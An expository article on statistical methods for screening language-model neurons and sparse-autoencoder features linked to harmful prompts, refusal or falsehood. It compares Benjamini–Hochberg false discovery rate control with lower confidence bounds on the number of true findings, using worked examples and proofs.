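# Screening neurons and features for safety-relevant behaviour: controlling the false discovery rate or bounding the number of true findings

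## What a screen tests and what the two guarantees say

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers before it picks the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. For safety, they look for places in the network that become active when a user asks for something harmful, when the model refuses, or when it writes something false. One common method, called a screen, is to run the same statistical test on every candidate place and keep those that pass. Geneticists screen thousands of genes in the same way, and they know that with so many tests, many candidates pass by chance alone.

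Statisticians have two kinds of guarantee here. Controlling the false discovery rate limits the average share of false entries in the list a researcher keeps, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) is the standard way to do it. A lower confidence bound is a number that the true count of real effects very probably reaches or exceeds, and a researcher can report it without listing any findings. The question is whether the bound can replace BH when the effects are weak and the tests are dependent.

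### Neurons, features and probes

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations, a number that the model recomputes for every token (a word or piece of a word). *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,060,864 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and 3,538,944 in the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which is usually called polysemanticity (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Sparse autoencoders are meant to get around this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps the activations to a much larger set of numbers and sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder uses these numbers as weights in a sum of fixed directions, one per number, that approximates the original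 activations. Training penalises both the approximation error and the total size of the weights, so only a few directions are in use at any moment. Each direction is a feature, and its weight on a given token is the feature's activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

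The word "feature" also has a wider sense. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on it. A direction from a sparse autoencoder is not guaranteed to meet this definition. They warn that many of these directions may be non-causal or illusory, which is one reason to test them.

An older tool is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations. *NeST* (2026) describes using a linear probe to separate malicious from benign prompts, then scoring each neuron by its weight in the probe. This works well for detecting harmful prompts but is less reliable for finding the responsible neurons, because the probe weighs all neurons jointly, and when two neurons carry nearly the same signal, either can get the weight. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that the neurons a sparse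 probe selects can predict very well and still be one of many equally good selections. The weights also have no error rate attached. A screen avoids the joint fit by testing each neuron or feature (each "unit") separately.

### One test per unit

In the typical screen a researcher collects harmful prompts and benign prompts, runs the model on all of them, and records how active each unit is, often at the last token of the prompt. Then comes one test per unit. A common choice is Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the two average activations by its standard error:

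t = (mean on harmful − mean on benign) / √(s²ₕ/nₕ + s²ᵦ/nᵦ)

where s² is the variance of the unit's activation within one kind of prompt and n is the number of prompts of that kind. From t the researcher computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the unit does not distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Zhao and colleagues do this for every neuron with 200 prompts of each kind and pass the p-values to BH.

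A unit's null hypothesis is that it has no effect of the kind tested. If that hypothesis is false, the unit is a true finding, but how useful that finding is depends on the null hypothesis. Suppose the harmful prompts are longer than the benign ones. A neuron that tracks prompt length will then differ between the two groups, so it counts as a true finding, and no correction for multiple testing will remove it. Templeton and colleagues caution similarly, about features related to deception, that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A screen that uses ablation removes or replaces a unit's activation and tests a different null hypothesis, that the output stays the same. Some units will be true findings in one kind of screen but not in the other.

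A screen needs correction because it tests so many neurons or features. When a null hypothesis is true, a well-calibrated p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a 5% chance of falling below 0.05. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses the example of an autoencoder with 32,000 features. If none of them had any effect, about 1,600 would still have p-values below 0.05. If none of the million neurons of Qwen2.5-7B had any effect, about 53,000 would.

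A blunt remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With 32,000 features, the cut-off becomes 0.05/32,000, or about 0.0000016, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. Researchers sometimes want that guarantee. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a screen of 24,576 features in the small language model GPT-2 Small, uses Holm's method, which is slightly less severe than Bonferroni, rather than BH because a person then reads and interprets each feature that passes. Such strict cut-offs also exclude many real effects.

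### How Benjamini–Hochberg draws up its list

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed to tolerate some false entries so long as they remain a small share of the list. The researcher chooses a level q, say 10%, and then:

1. sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, p(1) ≤ p(2) ≤ … ≤ p(m);
2. finds the largest k for which p(k) ≤ kq/m;
3. rejects the null hypotheses that belong to the k smallest p-values, and puts those units on the list.

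Here are ten invented p-values, with q = 10%, so that the threshold rises by 0.01 at each rank.

| Rank k | p(k) | Threshold kq/m | p(k) at or below threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.09 | no |
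| 10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | no |

The largest rank with a "yes" is 5, so BH lists the first five units, including the unit at rank 3, which misses its own threshold. People new to the procedure tend to stop at the first "no", which is a stricter rule and would list only two units here.

The BH thresholds limit the estimated share of false findings on the list. If the cut-off is p(k), the list has k entries, and we would expect at most about m × p(k) null units to fall below the cut-off by chance. The ratio m × p(k)/k is a rough and somewhat pessimistic estimate of the false share, and BH takes the longest list for which this estimate does not exceed q. The estimate is 10 × 0.047/5 = 9.4% at rank 5 and 35% at rank 6. With q = 5% instead of 10%, only the first unit would stay on the list.

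Every threshold depends on the number of tests m, so it matters what goes into the screen. In Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Including those features would make every threshold almost three times as strict without adding any findings.

Benjamini and Hochberg gave drug screening as one use for false discovery rate control. A researcher testing many chemicals wants as many candidates as possible, but too many false leads would burden the confirmatory phase. A neuron screen with follow-up experiments involves much the same trade-off.

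### What "FDR 10%" promises

Let R be the number of units on the list and V the number of those that are false. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, or zero when the list is empty. It describes the researcher's actual list, but the researcher cannot know it because V is unknown. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of the FDP over imagined repetitions of the study. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that with independent tests their procedure keeps the FDR at or below q.

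Simulations show the difference because the real effects are known. In one from University of Helsinki lecture notes, 100 of 1,000 tests have a real effect. A plain cut-off of 0.05 gives 139 findings, 49 of them false. Bonferroni gives 27, all real. BH with q = 5% gives 66, 2 of them false, so the FDP is 3% in this run, though it would differ in another.

The FDP in a single study can be far from its average, as it is when there are no real effects. A simulation in the same notes draws 1,000 data sets, each of 1,000 null p-values, and applies BH with q = 10%. BH produces a non-empty list in 10.2% of the data sets. Every entry on those lists is false, so the FDP is 100% for those data sets and zero for the rest, and the average is about 10%, as expected. The guarantee holds even though a researcher with one of the non-empty lists is wrong about every entry. Benjamini and Hochberg noted that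 nobody can control the proportion in every study, because a single rejection makes it 100% when all null hypotheses are true.

"FDR 10%" means that the expected fraction of false entries is at most 10%, so the fraction in this particular list could be higher. Misreading the guarantee as a limit on the list itself is a common mistake, even in work devoted to statistical rigour. Enkhbayar selected 129 features linked to sentiment out of 512, using a different procedure (knockoffs, artificial decoy copies of the features) that also controls the FDR, with a target of 10%. The paper then suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", which the guarantee does not support. Twelve false entries would be unsurprising, and thirty would not contradict it. Zhao and colleagues make the same mistake in their introduction, where they describe FDR control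 as an upper bound on the fraction of mis-selected neurons, but their methods section correctly describes it as a limit on the expected fraction.

If the false discovery proportion (FDP) always stayed close to its average, the distinction between them would matter little. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, worry about cases where it does not, and an investigator believes that roughly a tenth of the findings are false when most of them are. How serious this concern is depends largely on the correlation between the tests.

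### A floor under the number of true findings

A lower confidence bound is a number L, computed from the data, such that

P(number of true findings ≥ L) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 5%, the statement "at least L of these effects are real" is wrong in at most 5% of repeated studies. Meinshausen and Rice (2006), in *Estimating the proportion of false null hypotheses*, constructed such bounds, expressed as a share of all tests, for an astronomical survey. Telescopes would watch a few thousand stars for brief dips in light caused by small bodies in the outer solar system passing in front of them. This would involve around 10¹¹ tests a year. The astronomers cared much more about how many such bodies there are than about which particular dips were real.

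The ten p-values above illustrate how a bound of this kind works. Five of them fall below a cut-off of 0.05, which must be fixed before looking at the data. If the tests are independent, the chance of more than two false findings is only about 1%, even if all ten null hypotheses are true. Allowing for only one is not enough, because the chance of more than one is nearly 9%. Allowing for two leaves at least three real findings among the five, so L = 3.

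BH with q = 10% picked the same five units. It guarantees that the false share of such lists, averaged across repetitions, is at most 10%. The bound limits how often a statement is wrong, and the statement here is that at most two of the five units, or 40%, are false. The 40% is the figure to use for judging how bad this one list might be, because the 10% only describes an average over repetitions.

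A bound can apply to any part of a screen. With BH, the researcher sets the error level and the procedure picks the units, but with the method in Goeman and Solari's *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2011), the researcher picks any set of units and gets a bound on how many of them are true findings. In their small example with three null hypotheses, the evidence is too weak to reject the second or the third individually, but strong enough to reject the claim that both are true. This establishes with, say, 95% confidence that at least one of the two effects is real, without showing which one. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) presents the same idea for large screens. The bounds for all possible sets hold simultaneously with the stated probability, so a researcher may choose the set after seeing the results.

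### Whether, how much, and which

Much of the confusion about what these methods can replace comes from treating three separate questions as one. The questions are whether the screen contains any true findings, how many it contains, and which units they are.

The statistician John Tukey had a story about the question of whether, which Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, retell. A young scientist runs 250 tests, finds 11 significant at the 5% level and is delighted, until an older colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey's remedy was to test the count itself:

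√N × (share significant − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

A value of 2 or more suggests that something is there. The young scientist's score is −0.43.

Suppose 2,000 of the 32,000 features in the earlier screen have p-values below 0.05, where chance would give 1,600. Tukey's score is about 10, so some of the effects are certainly real. If the tests are independent, the chance count has a standard deviation of about 39 and would exceed roughly 1,664 only one time in twenty, so at least 336 of the effects are real at 95% confidence. BH may well identify none of them, however. At q = 10%, it requires one p-value below about 0.000003, or two below 0.000006, and so on up the ranks. If the 336 effects are modest and scattered among some 1,600 false alarms, they may not meet any of these thresholds, so an empty BH list is poor evidence that a screen contains no real effects.

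Donoho and Jin show that this limit applies to any method, not just BH. In their model, most test scores are pure noise and a small fraction are shifted upwards by a fixed amount. In some settings, a test can reliably detect that shifted scores exist, but no method can reliably identify which ones they are. Their formula is for the limit of very many tests, so it gives only a rough guide here. With 63 real effects among 32,000 tests, it puts the smallest shift at which their existence can be detected at about 1.4 standard deviations. The largest of 32,000 pure-noise scores is typically around 4.

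BH can also do better than the count. Suppose ten features have overwhelming effects, with p-values of one in a trillion, and the others have none. BH identifies the ten. At a cut-off of 0.05, there are about 1,610 small p-values, but 1,600 would be expected if no feature had an effect, so the lower bound on the number of true findings is zero. A much smaller cut-off would have detected the ten, but the researcher has to choose it beforehand or accept a looser bound that remains valid after searching over cut-offs.

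### Weak effects and dependent tests

de Uña-Álvarez (2025) calls effects weak when the truth lies close to the null hypothesis. Donoho and Jin's definition is more practical: an effect is weak if it is too small to detect individually once the researcher has corrected for the number of tests. On this definition weakness is partly a property of the study. Take a unit whose average activation differs between harmful and benign prompts by d standard deviations. With n prompts of each kind, its test score is centred on about d × √(n/2). For d = 0.2 and 200 prompts of each kind that is 2, which gives a p-value near 0.05 and disappears among 32,000 tests. With 2,000 prompts of each kind it is 6.3, and the p-value is below one in a billion. The changeover, where the typical score for such a unit is enough to pass even the strictest BH threshold with q = 10%, comes at about 1,100 prompts of each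 kind.

This affects how much anyone needs a method for weak effects. A geneticist with too few patients has to use the sample available, but an interpretability researcher can often write or generate more prompts, and a single run of the model on a prompt yields the activations of every unit. Ablation takes much more compute, since in the plain version each unit needs a separate run on each prompt. If weak effects are a lasting problem anywhere in this field, they are more likely to be one for ablation.

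Tests in a neuron screen are nearly always dependent, meaning that their results tend to move together, because every unit is tested on the same prompts and many units are correlated. One odd batch of benign prompts can push hundreds of p-values down together. In the example with 2,000 small p-values, suppose the 32,000 features came in blocks of 100 that behaved identically. Chance would still give 1,600 small p-values on average, but the standard deviation would be about 390 instead of 39. A count of 2,000 would then be unsurprising, and the bound of 336 would drop to zero. Real features are not identical copies, so this is an extreme case, but a counting bound that assumes independence can be badly wrong when the tests are dependent. Meinshausen and Bühlmann, in *Lower bounds for the number of false null hypotheses*, construct bounds that hold under general and unknown dependence. BH has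 guarantees under independence and under certain kinds of dependence.

De Uña-Álvarez argues that FDR control can be too conservative when effects are weak, and proposes instead a lower bound on the number of real effects with p-values below a fixed threshold. The choice is still fairly open for neural networks. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists multiple-testing methods for screens of thousands of neurons among the things statisticians could still develop. The choice also depends a good deal on what the screen is for. Someone who intends to clamp or remove the neurons behind refusal has to know which ones they are, and they can't get that from a count of 336. The count may be enough if the question is whether refusal depends on a handful of neurons or on hundreds, and in that case an empty list could mislead.

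## Proofs that tie one family of lower bounds to Benjamini–Hochberg

If BH finds nothing at a given level, Goeman and Solari's lower bounds, in their usual form, are zero at the same level, so they do not help in the case where a lower bound looks most useful. The proof is short once the construction is clear, and the construction also explains how a researcher can count effects without being able to identify them.

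### Testing every set of units

Closed testing, a method from 1976, tests every set of units as well as each unit on its own. The null hypothesis for a set is that none of its units has an effect, so rejecting it means that at least one of them does. The procedure has three steps:

1. choose a test for sets (a "local test") that wrongly rejects a set without real effects with probability at most α;
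2. apply it to every possible set of units;
3. reject a set only if the local test rejects that set and every larger set that contains it.

The third step removes any need to correct for the number of sets. Let T be the set of all units that have no effect. The local test wrongly rejects T with probability at most α. If it does not reject T, closed testing cannot reject any subset of T, because it rejects a set only when the local test rejects every set containing it. All rejections are therefore simultaneously correct with probability at least 1 − α. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, an introduction to the field, stresses that the whole proof depends on the test of T.

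The usual local test is the Simes test. For a set of k units, it sorts their p-values and rejects if, for some j, the j-th smallest is at most jα/k. With two units, it rejects if the smaller p-value is at most α/2 or both are at most α. BH uses the same thresholds, so the Simes test rejects a set exactly when BH, run on that set alone at level α, would list at least one unit. If the tests are independent and none of the units has an effect, this happens with probability exactly α.

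### An example with four p-values

Take four units A, B, C and D with p-values 0.026, 0.030, 0.033 and 0.40, and let α = 0.05. The BH thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. A and B miss theirs, but C meets 0.0375, so BH lists A, B and C. Bonferroni would need a p-value of 0.0125 and finds nothing. Closed testing goes through all fifteen sets:

| Sets | Simes test | Closed testing |
|---|---|---|
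| ABCD | rejects (third smallest is below 0.0375) | rejects |
| ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD | rejects (second smallest is below 0.0333) | rejects |
| AB, AC, BC | rejects (both are below 0.05) | rejects |
| AD, BD, CD | does not reject | does not reject |
| A, B, C | rejects (below 0.05) | does not reject |
| D | does not reject | does not reject |

Closed testing cannot reject A because it does not reject the pair AD, whose smaller p-value is 0.026 and would have to be 0.025 or less. B and C fail for the same reason. But closed testing does reject AB, AC and BC, so at 95% confidence each of these pairs contains at least one real effect. This means at most one of the three units is null and at least two have real effects, though the test does not identify which two.

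*Interpolation and Coherence in Multiple Testing* (Tran, Leung and Hemerik, 2026) uses the same pattern to show that a common way of tightening bounds misses that last inference, from three statements about pairs to "two out of three". The method combines two statements at a time and stops at "at least one out of three". The paper also proves that logic alone cannot improve a system of bounds if and only if the system comes from closed testing with some valid local test, correcting an earlier paper that attributed this property to the weaker notion of consistency. Any weakness of the bounds described here therefore comes from the choice of the Simes test.

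### A formula instead of 2^m tests

For any set S, the bound d(S) is the number of units in S minus the size of the largest subset of S that closed testing does not reject. S could contain as many nulls as that subset has units, but no more, so at least d(S) units in S must be real. For S = ABC, the largest unrejected subsets are single units, so d(S) = 3 − 1 = 2.

Nobody can test every subset of 32,000 features. Goeman, Meijer, Krebs and Solari, in *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, replace the search with an exact formula. It uses a number h, the size of the largest set that closed testing leaves unrejected in the whole screen. To find h, it is enough to look at the worst set of each size, the one with the largest p-values. In the example, the Simes test does not reject {0.40} or {0.033, 0.40}, but it rejects {0.030, 0.033,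 0.40}, so h = 2. The whole screen contains at most h null units and therefore at least m − h real ones. For any set S,

d(S) = max over u of [1 − u + |{i in S : h·pᵢ ≤ uα}|], with u running from 1 to the size of S.

For each u, the formula counts the units in S with p-values up to uα/h and subtracts u − 1, because at most u − 1 of those units can be null if the Simes test does not reject T, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. In that case, T has at most h units. If u of them had p-values at or below uα/h, the u-th smallest p-value in T would be at or below uα/|T|, and the Simes test would have rejected T.

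In the example, multiplying the p-values by h gives 0.052, 0.060, 0.066 and 0.80. With u = 1, the limit is 0.05 and no unit qualifies, which gives 0. With u = 2, the limit is 0.10 and three units qualify, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. With u = 3, the same three qualify, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. The maximum is 2, as before. For the set AB the formula gives 1, and for A alone it gives 0.

For a single unit, the rule reduces to h·p ≤ α, which is Bonferroni with h in place of m. This is Hommel's method, which is somewhat more powerful than Holm's and has the same guarantee. Meijer, Krebs and colleagues (2017) showed in *A shortcut for Hommel's procedure in linearithmic time* how to compute h in time that grows only slightly faster than the number of tests. The standard R routine took more than five hours for 500,000 p-values. They ran their algorithm on up to 50 million, more than enough to cover every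 neuron in a small language model.

The bounds add more to a list of named findings on some data sets than on others. Hemerik applies them at 95% confidence to 4,088 p-values from data on riboflavin production. Hommel's method identifies 54 findings there, while the bounds guarantee at least 104 real effects in the whole data set and at least 90 among the 100 smallest p-values. The bounds add nothing to Hommel's list for 279 p-values from house sales.

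### When BH finds nothing, the bound is zero

The bound for the whole screen is m − h. It is positive exactly when the Simes test rejects the set of all m units, which happens if and only if BH at level α lists at least one unit. So BH at 5% and the 95% bound always agree on whether the screen has found anything.

Goeman, Meijer and colleagues extend this to every set S:

(units in S that Hommel's method names) ≤ d(S) ≤ (units in S that BH lists at level α).

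They also identify the smallest group of units that carries all the information in the bounds. Removing every unit outside this group from S never changes d(S), and the group always lies inside the BH list. A set containing only units that BH did not select therefore has a bound of zero, whatever its size.

The upper limit is often far from tight. For the ten p-values of the previous section, where BH with q = 10% lists five units, the closed-testing bound at the matching confidence of 90% is one. The bound from counting small p-values was three, even at 95% confidence. The two bounds can differ much more in a big screen. Where the count gave 336, the closed-testing bound is zero if BH at 5% lists nothing.

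BH and the lower bound must be compared at the same error level. BH at 5% may return an empty list when the bound at 80% confidence is positive, but BH at 20% would then have listed something too.

The theorem is specific to the Simes test. That test rejects only if the p-values cross a BH threshold, so many mildly small p-values may not be enough. Other local tests add up evidence across the units in a set. Hemerik mentions that Fisher's test, which sums the logarithms of the p-values, can also support claims about a set without singling out its members. Closed testing with such a test could give a positive bound where BH selects nothing. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) derives closed-testing bounds as a special case of a principle for e-values, an alternative to p-values as a measure of evidence.

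### Running BH at a stricter level

BH also limits the bound from below, which gives BH users a confidence guarantee they may not know they have. Running BH at level qα keeps the FDP at or below q with probability at least 1 − α. For example, a researcher who wants 95% confidence that no more than 10% of a list is false can run BH at 10% × 5% = 0.5%.

The basic argument is due to Lehmann and Romano. BH at 0.5% keeps the average FDP at or below 0.5%. If the FDP exceeded 10% in more than one study in twenty, those studies alone would push the average above 0.5%. Goeman, Meijer and colleagues show that the 95% bound on the FDP of the list is below 10% × h/m, which is a little stricter because h/m is an upper bound on the share of null units in the screen. Their guarantee also covers all values of q simultaneously, so it still holds if q is chosen after seeing the results.

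Running BH at 0.5% instead of 10% makes the p-value cut-off twenty times smaller for a list of the same length. For a list of 400 features out of 32,000, BH at 10% would accept p-values up to 0.00125, or a score of about 3.2 standard errors in a two-sided test. BH at 0.5% would accept them only up to 0.0000625, or 4.0 standard errors. Since scores grow with the square root of the number of prompts, a feature that just qualifies at 10% would need about 50% more prompts to qualify at 0.5%.

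All of this assumes that the Simes test rejects the set of true nulls with probability at most α. Statisticians have proved this for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. Neuron screens mostly use two-sided tests on correlated neurons, for which the question is not fully settled even when the scores are Gaussian. Zhang (2026), in *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests*, proves that for any fixed number of tests the Simes test is valid at all sufficiently small levels, whatever the correlations. The proof gives no explicit threshold, so it does not establish validity at 5% for a screen of 32,000 tests. Zhang also gives a computer-assisted proof of validity at 5% for three tests.

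Wei (2026), however, proves in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* that with two-sided Gaussian tests the error rate of the Simes test is at most e ≈ 2.72 times its nominal level, for any correlations and any number of tests. For BH at 0.5%, the chance that 10% or more of the list is false is then at most 13.6% instead of 5%. Running BH at 0.18% would restore the 5%. Similarly, the bounds d(S) keep 95% confidence if the researcher computes them with α = 0.018. The older remedy, a robust version of the Simes test that Meijer and colleagues describe, needs a much larger correction. It makes no assumption about dependence, but it divides the threshold for a set of k units by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is about 11 for 32,000 features.

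### What happens in very large screens

Bonferroni and Hommel's method get weaker as a screen grows, because their cut-offs for identifying a unit shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests. If a researcher moves from 32,000 features to 34 million with the same prompts, the share of real effects that either method can identify falls towards zero. The bounds d(S) must hold for all 2^m sets at once, so one might expect them to do even worse.

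Goeman, Meijer and colleagues analyse a model in which each p-value comes independently from a mixture of null and real effects, and the mixture stays the same as the screen grows. There is enough signal at a given level if, for some x between 0 and 1, more than a share x of the p-values lies below x times that level, so the curve of sorted p-values dips below the BH line. If there is enough signal at level q, the BH list keeps growing in proportion to the screen. If there is enough at level qα, the largest list for which the bounds guarantee an FDP of at most q with confidence 1 − α also grows in proportion. As the screen grows, nearly all of what the bounds can guarantee comes from statements like the one about A, B and C, where some effects must be real but we cannot tell which.

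For normally distributed scores with a fixed shift, the condition holds at every level. With t-distributed scores, which is what a Welch test gives, it may hold only once there are enough prompts. But even where it does hold, the share of effects that survives can be tiny. Suppose 320 of 32,000 features have real effects of 0.2 standard deviations, and the tests are one-sided, independent and nearly normal. The limiting formulas then give approximately these numbers:

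| Prompts of each kind | Listed by BH at 5% | 95% lower bound on real effects | Listed by BH at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 450 | 90 | 30 | 20 |
| 800 | 250 | 145 | 150 |

With 200 prompts, the effects are weak in the sense of the previous section and the bound is uninformative, whereas a count of p-values below 0.05 would typically support a lower bound of about 120. With 800 prompts, the bound becomes informative, but BH already lists most of the real effects. The bound adds a firm minimum for how many of the listed features are real, but it does not detect effects that BH misses.

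The bounds have one advantage over BH when prompts are plentiful. Suppose 3,200 of the 32,000 features have real effects and the researcher keeps adding prompts. BH at 10% will eventually list all 3,200, but it will also keep listing about 316 null features, because its level permits them. The lower bound for the whole screen approaches 3,200. Goeman, Meijer and colleagues prove this kind of convergence for any set that makes up a fixed share of the screen, as both the number of tests and the amount of data grow. Their result does not extend to individual features or very small sets.

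### Bounds at 50% confidence

Requiring 95% confidence makes these bounds much lower. With α = 0.5, the same formula gives a bound that is correct in at least half of all studies. In the example with 320 real effects, this change raises the lower bound from 0 to about 15 with 200 prompts, from 30 to about 115 with 450, and from 145 to about 230 with 800.

Goeman and Solari proposed using the 50% bound to estimate the FDP. Goeman, Meijer and colleagues show that this estimate is never more than 2q for a list from BH at level q. For example, BH at 5% keeps the FDP below 10% in at least half of all studies, so the median FDP is below 10%. Keeping the FDP below 10% with 95% confidence requires BH at 0.5%.

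Hemerik, Solari and Goeman (2022), in *Flexible control of the median of the false discovery proportion*, get 50% bounds in a different way. If null p-values are spread symmetrically around 0.5, about as many should fall below 0.2 as above 0.8. Real effects rarely produce p-values above 0.8, so the number above 0.8 is a reasonable estimate of the number of false findings below 0.2. In their simulated example, 100 of 500 tests have real effects, and 180 p-values fall below 0.2 while 82 fall above 0.8. So at 50% confidence, at least 98 of the 180 are real. They then adjust the method so that the bounds hold simultaneously over a range of cut-offs, which lets the researcher choose the target for the FDP after seeing the data, whereas BH requires that choice in advance.

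This flexibility reduces power only slightly. In simulations with 1,000 independent tests, 100 of which are real effects with scores shifted by 3, their method finds 43% of the real effects at a target of 5%, and BH finds 50%. With a shift of 2, the figures are 4.5% and 5.9%, so the 50% guarantee does no better than BH for weak effects. On gene-activity data from cancer patients, with 10,042 tests, their method lists 125 findings at a target of 5% and BH lists 163. At a target of 1%, their method lists 24 and BH lists 12.

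Hemerik (2026), in *Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion*, develops the mirror idea for one-sided hypotheses, using test scores instead of p-values. The method can clearly outperform BH when most hypotheses are false and the effects go in the expected direction. In a sample of 100 house sales, it rejects 27 of 31 hypotheses, while BH rejects 16. A screen in which 1% of the features matter is close to the opposite case, and Hemerik notes that power is low when the expectation is wrong. The finite-sample proof also assumes that the scores of real effects are independent of the null scores, which is unlikely for neurons measured on the same prompts. Hemerik found no simulation in which the method failed without this assumption.

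A researcher mainly gives up protection in screens with no real effects. BH at 5% produces a non-empty list in at most 5% of such screens. In simulations by Hemerik and colleagues with independent tests and no real effects, at least one of the 50% bounds was wrong in 49.9% of runs, as the theory predicts. A researcher can restore the protection by first testing at the 5% level whether the screen contains any effects, and stopping if the test is not significant.

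The median also doesn't reflect how high the FDP is in the worse half of studies. If a method gave a perfect list in 51% of studies and an entirely false one in the other 49%, its median FDP would be zero and its average 49%. Strong correlation between tests makes such results more likely. Hemerik therefore recommends controlling the median rather than the FDR only where there is a specific reason, such as much better power or weaker assumptions, and Hemerik and colleagues advise computing a confidence interval as well. A 50% bound is reasonable for deciding how many features to carry into a follow-up experiment, where a wrong guess wastes some compute, but it is weak support for a published claim that at least 100 features take part in refusal.

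## Proofs about bounds that count small p-values

The Simes-based bounds are zero whenever BH finds nothing, because both methods need at least a few very small p-values. A bound that counts the p-values below a moderate cut-off, such as 0.05, does not need any of them to be tiny. *Controlling the number of significant effects in multiple testing* (de Uña-Álvarez, 2023) gives a formula for such a bound that is simple enough to work out by hand.

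### Subtracting what chance would produce

The researcher fixes a cut-off γ before looking at the data and counts the p-values at or below it. Some belong to real effects and the rest to null units. Suppose the tests are independent and each unit is null with probability π0. A null p-value falls below γ with probability γ, so the number of null p-values below the cut-off follows a binomial distribution with m trials and success probability γπ0. Its mean is mγπ0 and its standard deviation is √(mγπ0(1 − γπ0)). In a large screen it exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations with probability α, where z = 1.645 for α = 5%. Subtracting the mean and this margin from the count gives

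L = (count of p ≤ γ) − mγπ0 − z·√(mγπ0(1 − γπ0)).

With probability 1 − α, at least L of the p-values below γ belong to real effects. The proof does not depend on how strong the effects are. For small screens, the exact binomial quantile can replace the mean and margin.

The share of null units, π0, is unknown. The safe choice is π0 = 1, which calculates the number of small p-values expected by chance as if every unit were null. The resulting method is SGoF (sequential goodness of fit), which geneticists already used for weak effects. De Uña-Álvarez shows that it gives a valid lower bound.

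Suppose 620 of the 10,000 features in a screen have p-values below 0.05. Chance alone would give 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 21.8, so the margin is 1.645 × 21.8 ≈ 36. The lower bound is L = 620 − 500 − 36 = 84, meaning that at least 84 of the 620 features have real effects, at 95% confidence.

BH may still find nothing. If the 620 small p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, the k-th smallest is about 0.00008k, sixteen times the BH threshold of 0.000005k at q = 5%. BH would then find nothing at any q below about 81%, the share of the small p-values that chance would explain (500/620).

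Real effects usually push p-values somewhat closer to zero than that. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 features have real effects, each shifting its test score by one standard error on average. With two-sided tests, about 170 of these and 450 of the 9,000 null features have p-values below 0.05, again 620 in total. BH at 5% selects no features in nearly four out of five such screens. L is 84, about half of the 170 real effects below 0.05. The margin accounts for 36 of the difference, and the other 50 comes from setting π0 = 1 when its true value is 0.9.

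That caution also makes the stated confidence too low. In this screen, L would be wrong only if more than 536 null p-values fell below 0.05. The expected number is 450, and fewer than one screen in ten thousand would exceed 536. De Uña-Álvarez proves that whenever a fixed share of the effects is real, the actual confidence of the SGoF bound approaches 100% as the screen grows.

### Estimating the share of null units

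The statistician John Storey estimates π0 by doubling the share of p-values above 0.5. This works because half of all null p-values should lie above 0.5, where strong effects almost never land. In the screen with 1,000 weak effects, about 4,825 p-values lie above 0.5, so the estimate is 0.965. The true value is 0.9, and the estimate is higher because a third of the weak effects also have p-values above 0.5. Overestimating π0 is safe because it makes L smaller.

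The formula for L needs a wider margin when π0 is estimated. When chance puts unusually many null p-values below 0.05, it tends to leave fewer above 0.5. This lowers the estimate of π0, and the two errors add up. De Uña-Álvarez derives the corrected variance, which for Storey's estimate is mγπ0(1 + 2γ) instead of mγπ0(1 − γπ0). In a screen of 10,000 p-values without real effects, leaving out the correction raises the error rate from 5% to about 6% at a cut-off of 0.05, and to nearly 11% at 0.2.

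With the corrected margin, L rises from 84 to 99 in the example. The gain is smaller when real effects are rare. For 10,000 tests, the estimate of π0 has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so it cannot distinguish a screen in which 1% of the features matter from one in which none do. If the estimate is exactly 1, the wider margin reduces L to 81, slightly below the 84 from SGoF. In a search for a few hundred neurons among a million, setting π0 = 1 barely lowers L.

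### Rejecting the L smallest p-values

De Uña-Álvarez also turns the bound into a list by rejecting the null hypotheses with the L smallest p-values. Let FP be the number of false entries on the list, TP the number of real effects on it, and FN the number of real effects that have p-values below γ but are not on it. The guarantee is that FP exceeds FN with probability at most α. The list has L = FP + TP entries, and FN + TP real effects have p-values below γ. FP therefore exceeds FN exactly when L exceeds the number of real effects with p-values below γ, which happens with probability at most α.

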